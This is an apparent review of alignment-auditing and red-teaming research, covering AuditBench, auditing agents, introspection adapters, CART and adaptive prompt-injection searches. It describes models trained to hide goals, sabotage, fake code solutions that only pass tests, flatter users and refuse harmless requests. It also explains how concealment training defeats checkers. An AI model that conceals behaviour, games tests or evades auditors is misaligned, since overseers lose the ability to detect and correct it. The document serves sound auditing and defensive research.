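In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic had four teams of researchers play such a game. The target had learned to exploit systematic mistakes in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. It gave answers that reward models overrate and concealed that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams discovered this objective.

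People can't play the same game twice, because they already know the answer. Expert auditors are also scarce and differ in skill, so four teams are too few to show which methods work. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025 by Trenton Bricken and colleagues, replaces the human teams with AI agents, which can restart the same game with no memory of the answer as often as needed.

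One of these agents, the investigator, can talk to the target, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. In an example from Anthropic, the agent used these tools and came to suspect that the target recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing. A single run of the investigator succeeded 13% of the time in the game that the human teams had played. Runs often failed because the agent fixed on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

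Pooling runs helped less than one might expect. Four independent runs, each with a 13% chance of success, would include at least one success 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴). If Anthropic pooled more than four runs, either the runs tended to miss the same things or the combined answer sometimes left out a correct finding. Both success rates may also be too high, because Anthropic developed and tested the agent on the same game.

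Another agent held hundreds of conversations in parallel to look for worrying behaviours, and found 7 of 10 planted ones. A person then had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. A third agent wrote fixed evaluations for behaviours that a researcher had described. In 88% of runs, its evaluation distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it. The agents did better at writing a test for a known behaviour than at discovering an unknown one, though the tasks and targets differed too much for an exact comparison.

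These games include no harmless models, so they don't show how often an auditor would wrongly accuse one. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with two benign models and three that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their behaviour, and five models are too few to estimate an error rate.

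### How AuditBench plants and conceals behaviours

AuditBench contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta. Each plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost every conversation. Others appear only in particular situations. One model praises everything that researchers from Anthropic show it but treats other users normally. Another favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another invents citations when someone asks for sources on AI safety.

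Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. In one, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displayed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations. In the other, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents about researchers who had discovered the behaviour in PRISM-4, and the model began to behave as the documents described.

When asked, models trained on documents described their hidden behaviour in response to about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on conversations in response to about 9%, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. To reduce these confessions, the researchers collected prompts that had produced them, rewrote the answers to leave the confessions out, and trained the models on the rewritten answers. A stricter version, which uses a method called KTO, also trained the models away from the original confessions and reduced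 the rates to about 2% and 1% respectively. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways and concealed it in two ways, which gave four models per behaviour and 56 in all. Every model still displayed its behaviour more than the original Llama did.

### The checker and its ten guesses

The checker in AuditBench is an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can set the target's instructions, send it messages and continue a conversation over several turns, and it keeps a log of observations and a list of suspected behaviours. After writing 25,000 tokens, excluding tool output, it must narrow this list to ten guesses. A judge model then decides whether any guess describes the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues tried 13 sets of tools and ran the checker 16 times on every target with each set, for 896 runs per set.

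Allowing ten guesses makes success easier, since only one has to be right. The score therefore measures recall and ignores false reports. A successful list of ten different guesses usually has a precision of only 10%, unless other guesses describe real faults that Llama already had. An agent could also earn credit by always listing common suspicions, such as flattery. Running an agent that guesses without talking to the target would show how much this inflates the scores.

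Luck probably plays little part in identifying unusual behaviours. One target trained on documents argues against specific laws to regulate AI. Using conversation alone, the checker named this behaviour in only 1 of 16 runs, even with ten guesses per run. But anyone given ten such guesses about a real model would have to investigate them all without knowing whether any was correct.

### Free conversation, standard scenarios and varied prompts

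The table shows how often the checker succeeded with some of these sets of tools. It could always hold ordinary conversations as well.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from a standard set of scenarios | 30.9% |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| User messages written by the target, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |

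The transcripts came from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating test conversations from short scenario descriptions. Sheshadri and colleagues ran its 106 default scenarios three times on each target and kept the 50 conversations that a judge model rated most concerning or bizarre. The checker could read summaries of all 50 and open any conversation in full.

The transcripts helped the checker identify some planted behaviours and made it worse at identifying others. One behaviour is to defer to users even when they are wrong. The checker identified it in 41 of 64 runs with the transcripts and 17 of 64 without them. Another is to care strongly about animal welfare and withhold information that might help someone harm an animal. The checker identified this one in 37 runs with the transcripts and 60 without them. These two changes almost cancel out, so nearly all of the drop in the overall success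 rate, from 35.5% to 30.9%, comes from the other twelve behaviours. With a different list of behaviours, the transcripts might have raised the average.

The experiment is only a partial comparison of exploratory and fixed testing, although its result favours exploration. No checker worked from the scenarios alone, because the one with transcripts could still hold its own conversations. Petri also adapts to the target's replies within each conversation, so only the scenarios were fixed. Most of them give the target a dramatic opportunity for sabotage, and they were not designed to reveal behaviours such as growing peppier as a conversation goes on. Scenarios written for a wider range of behaviours might have done much better. The budgets were also unequal, since the roughly 318 Petri conversations per target did not count towards the checker's 25,000 tokens. The experiment does show that giving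 a checker the results of poorly matched tests can make it miss things it would have found by itself.

The most successful tools generated many varied prompts. In text completion, the target continues raw text instead of answering as an assistant, and may reveal things it has learned to leave out of its answers. In prefilling, the checker writes the first words of the target's reply. The target can also write the user's next message. None of these tools helped when the checker had to write the prompts itself, and success rates stayed between 34.5% and 35.0%. They helped only when a second copy of Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 20 or 100 different prompts at a time, ran them all and returned the results. The checker could give this helper a hint about what to look for.

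Much of the gain therefore came from running more tests and more varied ones. A single request could produce 100 extra responses from the target while using almost none of the checker's budget. In the AgenTest experiments, too, better tests had mattered far more than adapting tests to earlier results.

The checker's success rate also varied widely between targets. With text completion and the helper, it succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the milder concealment training and 82.6% on those with the stricter kind. For the overall average to be 58.0%, its success rate on models trained on conversations must have been only about 31%. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own secret may well reproduce parts of them when it continues a text, but developers would rarely have trained a real model on detailed reports of its hidden faults.

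In other cases, the checker used a tool's output to design its next test. With conversation alone, it rarely discovered that one model praises researchers from Anthropic, because that model behaves normally with everyone else. But when the helper had the target write users' messages, some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. The checker then compared how the target treated people from different AI companies and saw the favouritism. It identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and in 14 of 16 on another.

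### Why good evidence often went unused

Sheshadri and colleagues found that several tools produced useful evidence when tested separately but did not make the checker more successful. They give three reasons for this.

When checkers had text completion without the helper, they didn't use text completion at all in two thirds of runs. As a result, they succeeded in only about 15% of runs on behaviours that the helper's version reliably exposed. They also used prefilling badly, often starting the target's reply with words it would probably have produced anyway.

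Other tools produced false leads, as in the earlier example with 300 probes. Checkers that read the Petri summaries sent the target about a third as many probes as those with conversation alone. Half of them used these probes to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as the suspicion that the target was trying to preserve itself, which checkers without summaries almost never raised. Honesty steering, which alters the target's internal activity, is meant to make its answers more honest, but it often made targets admit to faults they did not have. The checker investigated these, and its overall success rate fell to 22.3%.

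In the remaining cases, the checker had the right evidence but never formed the right hypothesis. One target writes code that returns the answers the tests expect when it cannot solve a programming problem. An interpretability tool showed that the model was representing the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The checker then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but did not test whether the target was faking solutions. The Petri summaries for the target that becomes more enthusiastic over time described this change directly, but checkers took it for an attempt to please the user.

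Agents exploring web and Android applications also often failed to report defects they had already triggered. In both kinds of experiment, the checker lacked a good enough criterion for what counts as a fault. A judge model that is told what the planted behaviour is can easily recognise evidence of it in a transcript, but a checker has to choose among a vast number of possible explanations. This is a reason for caution about scalable oversight, because a person who reviews only the checker's final guesses will not see evidence that the checker recorded but misinterpreted.

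### The hardest targets

The checker's success depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues trained the target. Averaged across tools, it identified the behaviour in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and given the milder concealment training, but in only 22.2% of runs on models trained on conversations and given the stricter concealment training. Nine of the twelve additional tools lowered its success rate on these hardest models, and none raised it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

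Interpretability tools followed the same pattern. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but on models with the stricter concealment training they lowered it by 3.5 points for those trained on documents and 3.8 points for those trained on conversations. A developer who tested these tools only on the easiest models would conclude that they help.

All four groups contain the same 14 behaviours, so the differences come from how the researchers planted and concealed them. Nobody knows which group most resembles a future model that has learned to hide something. The checker was a small model with a short budget, and a more capable one might do better on the hardest targets. Conversation alone has also not been enough to identify models that deliberately underperform on tests.

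### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

Researchers plant a behaviour by briefly training a finished model on examples of it, whereas natural behaviours emerge gradually as a side effect of training on a huge range of material. If the brief training leaves unusual traces, a tool may find the planted behaviour by detecting them, and it would then fail on a natural behaviour that lacks them.

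Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method used to train a quirk into a model affects how easily interpretability tools can detect it. They planted three harmless quirks in small models, including a preference for Italian food, using seven different methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often, but ease of detection still varied widely between methods. Mixing the quirk into the model's original training, which is more realistic, often made it harder to detect.

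The experiment also included models that acquired a quirk by imitating the answers of a model that had it. An investigator using an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words, found the quirk 16.3% of the time in these imitators, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly. The experiment tested interpretability tools on models with about a billion parameters, so it does not show how well a checker would do by talking to larger models.

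Brief training can also make a behaviour harder to find by damaging the model in other ways. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule when answering yes or no, and found that the models had lost some of their general ability to hold a conversation. One gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision, because it had been trained to answer with a single word. When Wang and colleagues retrained the models more gently, one interpretability tool improved most on those that had regained the most ability. Results on planted behaviours may therefore understate how well some tools work and overstate how well others do. This damage seems smaller in AuditBench, where three retrained models kept an average of 95.4% of Llama's performance at following instructions.

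The strongest evidence for the objection comes from natural behaviours. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three interpretability tools that had helped auditors find planted behaviours. An agent read a conversation in which a model had done something unexpected, and predicted whether a change to the prompt would stop it. None of the tools improved the agent's predictions. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted behaviour is often easy to spot because it shows up inside the model as a concept unrelated to the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, and the tools rarely showed that it was the cause. The result casts doubt on how far the tools' success in auditing games carries over to natural behaviours, although predicting the effect of a change is a different task from discovering a behaviour.

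Exploration by conversation works better, since the same study used it to find the behaviours. A model first read many responses from a target model and picked out something odd. An investigating agent then ran 5 to 15 experiments, changing the prompt each time and measuring how often the behaviour occurred. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 was explaining a program and, in 26 of 30 responses, misstated the range of numbers that its randomNum function could return. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. The agent concluded that the original names had misled the model.

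The checker used this method with the travel agent. Each investigation in the study cost about $1 to $2, and the researchers collected thousands of explanations. Recall is unknown, as it is for any natural failures. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that many of the explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong.

Some of the target models in AuditBench had an unplanned fault: after finishing an answer, they went on to invent the user's next message. Sheshadri and colleagues discovered this by having a model read 11,060 of the checker's transcripts and look for behaviours other than the planted ones. They found the fault in 20.3% of the transcripts they sampled, almost all from models with the stricter concealment training, and traced it to an error in the training data. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and ran the experiments again. On the worst-affected model,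 the rate of such responses fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the few that remained were false alarms. The fault had appeared in the checker's conversations while it was looking for something else, but only a second reader with different instructions noticed the pattern.

A fair comparison of checkers has to use behaviours planted in several ways, because the ranking of tools can change with the training method, as it did in AuditBench.

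### Exposing hidden behaviour by altering the target

A checker can miss a hidden behaviour because it never finds the situation that triggers it. Two newer methods avoid this search by altering the target model. One attaches an add-on trained on other models, and the other trains the target further.

An introspection adapter is a small set of additional parameters that makes a model describe its own hidden behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one on hundreds of models with known planted behaviours, then attached it to models outside the training set. On an earlier version of AuditBench, a checker with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) later added blends of two models to the training set for such an adapter, which raised the rate of correct descriptions on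 AuditBench models by 4.7 percentage points.

The adapter works less well on behaviours that were already in the underlying model when the adapter's training began. In tests of two behaviours, it described them in 22% and 26% of responses when the researchers had added them afterwards, but in only 8% and 10% when they had been there from the start. Someone auditing a newly released model would often face this harder case, because they would have no earlier version that lacks the behaviour. On a copy of the model from Marks and colleagues' game, the adapter revealed 16 of 52 planted habits but never the underlying goal, which was to please reward models.

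*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) presents limited-parameter fine-tuning, a method that tests for one suspected behaviour at a time. The auditor collects a few hundred blatant examples of the behaviour and briefly trains the target model on them, changing only a small, randomly chosen share of its trainable parameters. A model that already has the behaviour in hidden form should need less change to display it openly than a model that has to learn it from scratch.

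To measure this, the auditor scores how strongly the target displays the behaviour after the limited training, then divides by its score after the same training with all the parameters free to change. A ratio near 1 means the limited training was enough. The auditor compares this ratio with the one for another model believed not to have the behaviour, or for other behaviours the target is believed not to have. If the share of trainable parameters is too small, no model learns anything, and if it is too large, every model learns the behaviour. Shares between 3% and 25% usually worked.

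Kane and colleagues first trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions said that nobody would review their answers. Ten standard attacks, such as writing the start of the model's reply, could not distinguish these models from harmless ones. Limited training of 5% of the parameters distinguished all five, although the training examples never mentioned the lack of review. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B, the smaller model on which these versions were built. For these, the examples were related to the hidden behaviour but not identical to it. To find the model that opposes AI regulation, for instance, the researchers used answers that dismissed a company's internal safety checks and favoured rapid release. The researchers had selected models that clearly displayed the hidden behaviour, so the method might do worse on the rest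 of the benchmark.

The method also worked on natural behaviours. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code that it had not run, but none that made it lash out angrily at users or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained the model on examples of each behaviour, with 5% of the parameters free to change. The result was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two behaviours, which agrees with the search. The training used none of the prompts that the search had found.

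The method requires the auditor to suspect a behaviour and have examples of it, so it will miss unsuspected behaviours, just as a fixed evaluation would. The auditor also needs permission to train the target. Kane and colleagues did not measure how often the method misses a hidden behaviour or reports one that isn't there, and they did not compare it with other methods in a realistic audit. A positive result also doesn't show what triggers the behaviour, but an exploring checker could then work from a charter to find the triggers.

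## Direct comparisons of adaptive red-teaming with fixed prompt sets

AuditBench did not compare a checker that explores with a fixed set of tests used alone. Research on automated red-teaming, in which a language model writes prompts meant to make a system fail, comes closer. Several studies have tested the same targets with both this kind of search and a set of stored or randomly assembled prompts. The search usually produces more failures, but many may be the same failure in different words.

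### From generated questions to trained investigators

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used a 280-billion-parameter model to write questions for a chatbot built on the same model, and a classifier to flag offensive replies. Without feedback, the model wrote half a million questions, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew offensive replies. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the question-writing model whenever the chatbot's reply was offensive. The rate rose above 40%, but the questions became repetitive, with 78% containing the word "invisible".

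Penalizing the model for moving too far from its original way of writing reduced the repetition. With a stronger penalty, the trained model's questions were about as varied as those of paid human adversaries, and about as likely to draw offensive replies. Each method supplied 2,598 questions for this comparison, but the trained model had already asked the chatbot many others during training. The human questions were themselves offensive more often (36%, against at most 19% for reinforcement learning), which Perez and colleagues take as a sign that people and models find different failures.

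Later searches tried to prevent this loss of variety. Without its reward for variety, the search in *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) produced only a very narrow range of prompts. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) made novelty part of the reward. *Active Attacks* (2025) changes the target instead. After each round, the target is trained to resist the attacks found so far, so the search has to find different ones. Failures found in later rounds therefore come from an altered model, and a tester would need to confirm them on the original.

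In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025), the research organisation Transluce trains models as investigators. An investigator first learns to take a reply and write a prompt that could have produced it. Further training favours prompts that make the target model more likely to show a behaviour described in writing, and pushes the investigator towards strategies it has not yet used. One test measured success as the share of 25 attempts per description that produced the behaviour. This shows how reliably someone can bring out a behaviour they already have in mind, but a tester looking for hidden failures often has no such description.

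### How CART chooses its tests

*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) compares adaptive red-teaming with replay of stored prompts more directly than any earlier work. Its method, Closed-Loop Adaptive Red Teaming, comes from Microsoft Research. The method adapts by recording results and using them to plan the next test, without training any models.

CART starts each round by choosing a risk category, such as prompt injection or invented facts, and a strategy, such as putting the target under pressure or giving it misleading context. It may also retrieve a stored case as a starting point. The checker then writes a probe and describes a safe response. The target answers, or acts in a simulated environment if it is an agent. A judge model decides whether the target failed and rates the failure's severity, how far the harm could spread, how reproducible the failure seems and how confident the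 judge is. CART combines these ratings into a risk score out of 5, with non-failures scoring 0, and saves the result.

CART normally begins by testing each of its 12 risk categories once. Every fourth round it asks for a probe based on a stored case. In other rounds it mostly chooses categories by Thompson sampling, a standard rule for dividing a budget between options with unknown rates of success. If category r has had n tests and f failures, CART draws a random number from the distribution

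θᵣ ~ Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1)

and tests the category with the highest draw. The distribution represents what the results so far suggest about the failure rate. It is wide after a few tests and narrow after many.

Suppose category A has failed 4 of 10 tests, B has failed none of 10, and C has passed its only test. The distributions are Beta(5, 7), Beta(1, 11) and Beta(1, 2), with averages of 0.42, 0.08 and 0.33. CART would choose A about 63% of the time, C about 36% and B less than 1%. C gets many tests because one pass is little evidence of its failure rate. If C passes four more tests, its share falls to about 7%.

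The rule counts every failure, whether or not it is new. If all four failures in A had the same cause, A would still receive most of the tests. In one run of 99 rounds, the initial pass of 12 tests found no failures, and the next test found one. Of the 87 tests after the initial pass, 58 went to the two weakest categories.

A separate diversity rule is meant to stop the checker from repeating itself within a category. The checker sees short descriptions of the 12 most recent probes and the 5 that scored highest. It must change something in the next probe, such as the language, the setting, the user's role or the number of turns, and record what it changed. A pattern can return once its description drops off this list. The rule also covers only how a probe looks, so twenty probes in different settings can still expose the same fault.

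### Results for seven targets

The seven targets were Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-5.2, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2.6. In the main experiments, Claude was the checker and Gemini the judge. The stored cases came in three groups: 76 based mainly on published catalogues of AI risks, 760 from benchmarks of harmful requests, and 3,254 for agents that use tools. Replay sent each stored prompt to the target unchanged, and the same judge scored the answers.

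Every target with a replay result had a higher failure rate and a higher average risk score under adaptive testing. DeepSeek and Gemini were among the most vulnerable in all three groups. Claude resisted the first group comparatively well, but its failure rate on the harmful requests was much higher under adaptive testing than under replay. Grok's failure rate on those requests rose less, because replay had already exposed much of its weakness. GLM's rose by 15 percentage points.

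The gap was largest for tool-using agents, where replaying stored prompts found almost no failures. This may be partly because a stored prompt sent directly to an agent can fail to recreate the series of tool calls and retrieved documents in which a weakness appears. A fixed evaluation can include such a series if its author writes one.

Adaptive testing did not find more risk everywhere. For the harmful-request group, Zhang and colleagues also broke down the average risk score by the ability each test exercised. Three abilities have figures for all seven targets under both methods:

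| Average risk score, adaptive / replay | Judgement in specialist fields | Following instructions | Proper use of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 3.07 / 0.53 | 2.85 / 1.41 | 1.19 / 0.31 |
| Gemini | 0.64 / 0.66 | 0.77 / 0.57 | 0.00 / 0.26 |
| Claude | 0.06 / 0.17 | 1.60 / 0.07 | 0.00 / 0.04 |
| Grok | 0.99 / 0.35 | 1.22 / 0.39 | 1.15 / 1.08 |
| GLM | 0.56 / 0.30 | 0.31 / 0.45 | 1.17 / 0.11 |
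| Kimi | 0.87 / 0.07 | 0.17 / 0.52 | 0.00 / 0.12 |
| GPT | 1.01 / 0.02 | 0.22 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.08 |

Adaptive testing scored lower in 8 of the 21 comparisons. In four of them, all on tool use, it found no failures where replay had found some, so a developer who had replaced the stored prompts with CART would have missed these failures. CART may have run few tests of tool use once it began finding failures in other areas, but the table doesn't include test counts.

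### Forty-nine pairings of checker and judge

A further experiment paired each of the seven models as checker with each of the seven as judge, always with Kimi as the target and the first group of cases. Replay gave failure rates from 0% to 5.5% (about four of the 76 prompts), depending on the judge. The 49 adaptive runs all gave higher failure rates than replay did under any judge, from 8.1% (Gemini as checker, Claude as judge) to 77% (GPT as checker, Gemini as judge).

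According to Zhang and colleagues, the choice of checker explains 73.9% of the variation among the 49 runs and the choice of judge explains 5.6%. The remaining 20.5% comes from particular pairings of checker and judge and from chance. Zhang and colleagues ran each pairing only once, so they cannot separate these two sources.

Most of the variation explained by the choice of checker comes from one model, GPT. Its runs on this target averaged 57.8%, while the other six checkers averaged between 12.7% and 25.8%. Without GPT's seven runs, the checker explains about 40% of the variation and the judge about 22%. This weakens the evidence that the choice of checker generally matters far more than the choice of judge.

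GPT's results depended heavily on the judge, ranging from 27.7% with Claude as judge to 77% with Gemini. In an adaptive run, the judge both scores each answer and steers later tests towards whatever it counts as a failure, and either effect could explain the range. These rates changed by no more than 1.5 percentage points over the last 60 of 285 tests, which Zhang and colleagues treat as evidence of stability. This shows that each run had settled, but a second run with the same models might settle at a different rate.

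To check the judges, Zhang and colleagues took 282 cases from a run in which Kimi was checker, target and judge, and had the six other models review each one. The reviewers agreed with Kimi's verdict in 98.9% of 1,692 reviews and accepted its whole assessment, including reasons and scores, in 97.5%. Acceptance was lowest, at 89.7%, for cases about whether the target had expressed the right degree of uncertainty. The reviewers saw Kimi's judgement after making their own, which may have influenced their answers. They are also language models, so they may make the same mistakes as Kimi. Zhang and colleagues also left out GPT's probes, on which the measured rates differed most between judges.

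### What the higher failure rate can and cannot show

CART would have a higher failure rate than replay even if adaptation revealed nothing new. Suppose a target fails half of all tests in one category and 2% in each of the other eleven. Testing every category equally gives a failure rate of 6%. Putting two thirds of the tests in the weak category, as CART did with its two weakest categories in the 99-round run, gives 34%, although both approaches find the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues warn that their rates describe what a search found and do not estimate how often failures happen in use.

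The number of tests also differed. CART had a budget of 1,000 rounds per run for the group with 76 stored prompts. In the experiment with 49 pairings, where GPT was the checker, CART ran 285 tests per pairing. More tests give CART more chances to find a weak area and return to it, though they do not by themselves raise a failure rate.

The two methods also tested for different things. Most stored prompts in the second group ask for something harmful, and a target passes by refusing. CART also tests whether the target refuses harmless requests, invents facts or makes false claims about its identity. In that group, these categories had some of the highest failure rates, while direct attempts to get round the target's safety rules had some of the lowest. Part of CART's lead therefore comes from looking for failures that the stored prompts weren't designed to test. A fixed evaluation with a wider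 range of prompts might have found them too.

Finally, CART had a strong model write new probes, whereas replay used prompts taken largely from public sources, which developers may already have trained their models to handle. Zhang and colleagues did not run a control in which the same strong model wrote new probes without seeing any results, which would separate the value of fresh probes from the value of feedback. They say their results are descriptive and do not establish how much each component contributed, and they call for a comparison with fixed and randomly expanded test sets on matched budgets.

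### Comparisons with equal budgets

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026), from the financial company Capital One, compares random and adaptive selection of attack instructions. Each instruction given to the attacking model combined a harmful request with a tactic for disguising it, drawn from about 50,000 requests and 13,000 tactics. One method combined them at random. The other used a version of Thompson sampling in which a small neural network predicts which combinations will succeed, so each result also informs the choice among similar combinations. Each method had 10,000 attempts, with the same attacker and judge.

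The researchers tried the adaptive method in two settings, one that favours exploring and one that favours what has already worked. The table shows the number of successful attacks and, in brackets, the number of different requests among them.

| Target | Random | Adaptive, favouring exploration | Adaptive, favouring past successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2,521 (2,408) | 3,626 (3,021) | 5,673 (2,613) |
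| Llama-3-70B | 876 (864) | 1,552 (1,321) | 4,500 (1,052) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,830 (1,763) | 2,465 (2,240) | 5,579 (1,900) |

On Llama-3-70B, the setting that favours past successes produced five times as many successful attacks as random choice but only 22% more distinct requests. The exploring setting produced about a third as many successful attacks as the first setting, but 53% more distinct requests than random choice. It produced the most distinct requests for all three targets, so adaptation helped even after removing repeats. The advantage was much smaller in distinct requests than in successful attacks, and distinct requests may still expose the same weakness.

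Some of what the adaptive method learned on one model transferred to another. Zymet and colleagues trained the version that favours past successes on Mistral-7B, then ran it on Llama-3-70B without further learning. It succeeded in 25.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for random choice and 45.0% for the version that learned on Llama. A fixed evaluation built from another model's failures might provide a similar part of the benefit of adaptation.

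*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) includes controls that isolate the effect of test choice even more closely. The method uses a target's earlier answers and other models' results to predict which questions the target will get wrong, then has a language model write new questions like them. One control uses the same instructions but picks the example questions at random. With 100 tests per run and 10 runs per method, ProEval found failures at about two to five times the rate of other methods that generate questions with language models, and the failures it found were more varied. The tests covered reasoning and arithmetic, where a wrong answer is easy to recognise.

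Another study from Google DeepMind, *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), had mixed results. It compared stored conversations with a small model trained by reinforcement learning to provoke a given failure. One task was to make the target withdraw a correct answer when a user objected. The stored conversations succeeded 20.6% of the time on the oldest target and at most 1.4% of the time on the other four. The trained model's success rates ranged from 18% to 58%. Before training, the same model with the same instructions succeeded less than 3% of the time, so learning from the target accounts for nearly all of the gain on this task.

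The second task was to make the target forget a preference that the user had mentioned earlier, such as a dietary restriction. On three of the five targets, the stored tests succeeded 35% to 40% of the time, compared with 15% to 25% for the trained model. The trained model did better on the two largest targets. The task had only 20 stored tests, so each one accounts for five percentage points of their success rate.

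The budgets in that study differed greatly, as training took a few thousand queries and the first task had 73 stored tests. The trained model also tended to settle on one pattern. On one target, a single form of objection worked in 51.6% of cases, but this still counts as only one finding. Training on different individual examples led to different patterns, so running several separate searches may restore some variety.

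*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2026) compares adaptive testing with existing benchmarks by counting groups of similar failures. ProbeLLM divides its tests between new topics and variations on questions the target has already got wrong. An algorithm then groups the failures by topic and type of error. On four targets, the failures ProbeLLM found formed 10 to 19 groups, while those from the benchmarks formed 2 to 6. For Llama-3.1-8B, ProbeLLM's failures formed 19 groups and the benchmarks' formed 4, even though about 240 failures from each source were grouped. Few groups contained failures from both sources, which supports the claim that adaptive and fixed tests find different failures.

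These counts depend on how the algorithm separates failures into groups. It also left 32% to 51% of ProbeLLM's failures ungrouped on the five models with reported figures. Because ProbeLLM looks for unfamiliar topics, some of its extra groups may reflect a wider range of subjects more than additional causes of error.

### How much depends on luck

A few chance events early in a search can determine whether it succeeds. Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Large Empirical Case Study* using Go-Explore, an algorithm that keeps an archive of situations it has reached and returns to them to explore further. They ran it 28 times to look for ways to make an agent built on GPT-4o-mini obey malicious instructions hidden in files. They counted any suspicious episode as a finding, but counted it as a verified attack only if the hidden instructions had led directly to a successful dangerous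 action. Between 70% and 90% of findings were false alarms.

The researchers compared two rules for deciding whether a situation is new. The simple rule depended only on which tools the agent had used, while the detailed rule also depended on what the user had asked. They tested both rules with the same five random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices).

| Random seed | 42 | 123 | 456 | 789 | 1337 | Average |
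|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings with the simple rule | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Findings with the detailed rule | 16 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4.6 |

On seed 42, the detailed rule produced 16 findings and the other rule produced 2. Bhatt and colleagues attribute an eightfold spread in outcomes to the seed, but that figure compares the two rules on this one seed. They are still right that results depend heavily on the seed, since the detailed rule's findings ranged from 0 to 16 across seeds. A test on seed 42 alone would have made the detailed rule look far better, but both rules average exactly 1.75 findings on the other seeds.

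The study also tested extra rewards for behaviour that looked like progress towards an attack. With the detailed rule, the rewards cut findings from 16 to 1 and the agent's tool calls from 84 to 7. With the simple rule, they raised findings from 2 to 18, none of which was a verified attack. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that such rewards are harmful. But both comparisons used only seed 42, and one finding is not unusual compared with the detailed rule's results on the other four seeds. The drop in tool calls is better evidence that the search had collapsed.

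Again, one method found more attacks and another found more types of attack. One search with several enhancements found five verified attacks, all of the same type. Three simpler searches, which used different strategies and shared the same total time, together found two attacks of different types. The study did not test a fixed set of prompts, and it took its figures for manual testing and random inputs from typical values in the literature, so it does not show whether Go-Explore beats either of those methods.

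### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test of exploration needs at least three groups of tests on the same target. The first group replays stored prompts. In the second, the checker writes new probes from those prompts without seeing any results. In the third, the same checker sees each result before writing the next probe. Comparing the first two groups measures the value of new probes, and comparing the last two measures the value of adapting to results.

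All three need the same charter, so that none gains by looking for kinds of failure that the others ignore. They also need the same budget, which should cover the tokens used by the checker and judge as well as the target. If a search trains a model, the budget should include every query used in training. It should also include the work of writing the stored prompts.

The judge should not know which group a transcript came from, and people should check a sample of its verdicts, including some passes. The researchers should then repeat each reported failure from a clean start and merge those with the same cause. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes measures suited to a fixed query budget, including unique confirmed failures per unit of time, the range of categories covered, the false-report rate and how often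 a failure recurs. Planted behaviours would also let the researchers measure recall, and a list of the failures that only one group found would show how far the methods complement each other.

Each group also needs repeated runs, like those Sheshadri and colleagues did in AuditBench. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) lists the investigator's sampling, the target's sampling and the judge's scoring among the sources of variation between runs of a trained investigator. Five runs may be too few, because the detailed rule's average in the Go-Explore study has a standard error of nearly 3 findings, about as large as the difference between the two rules.

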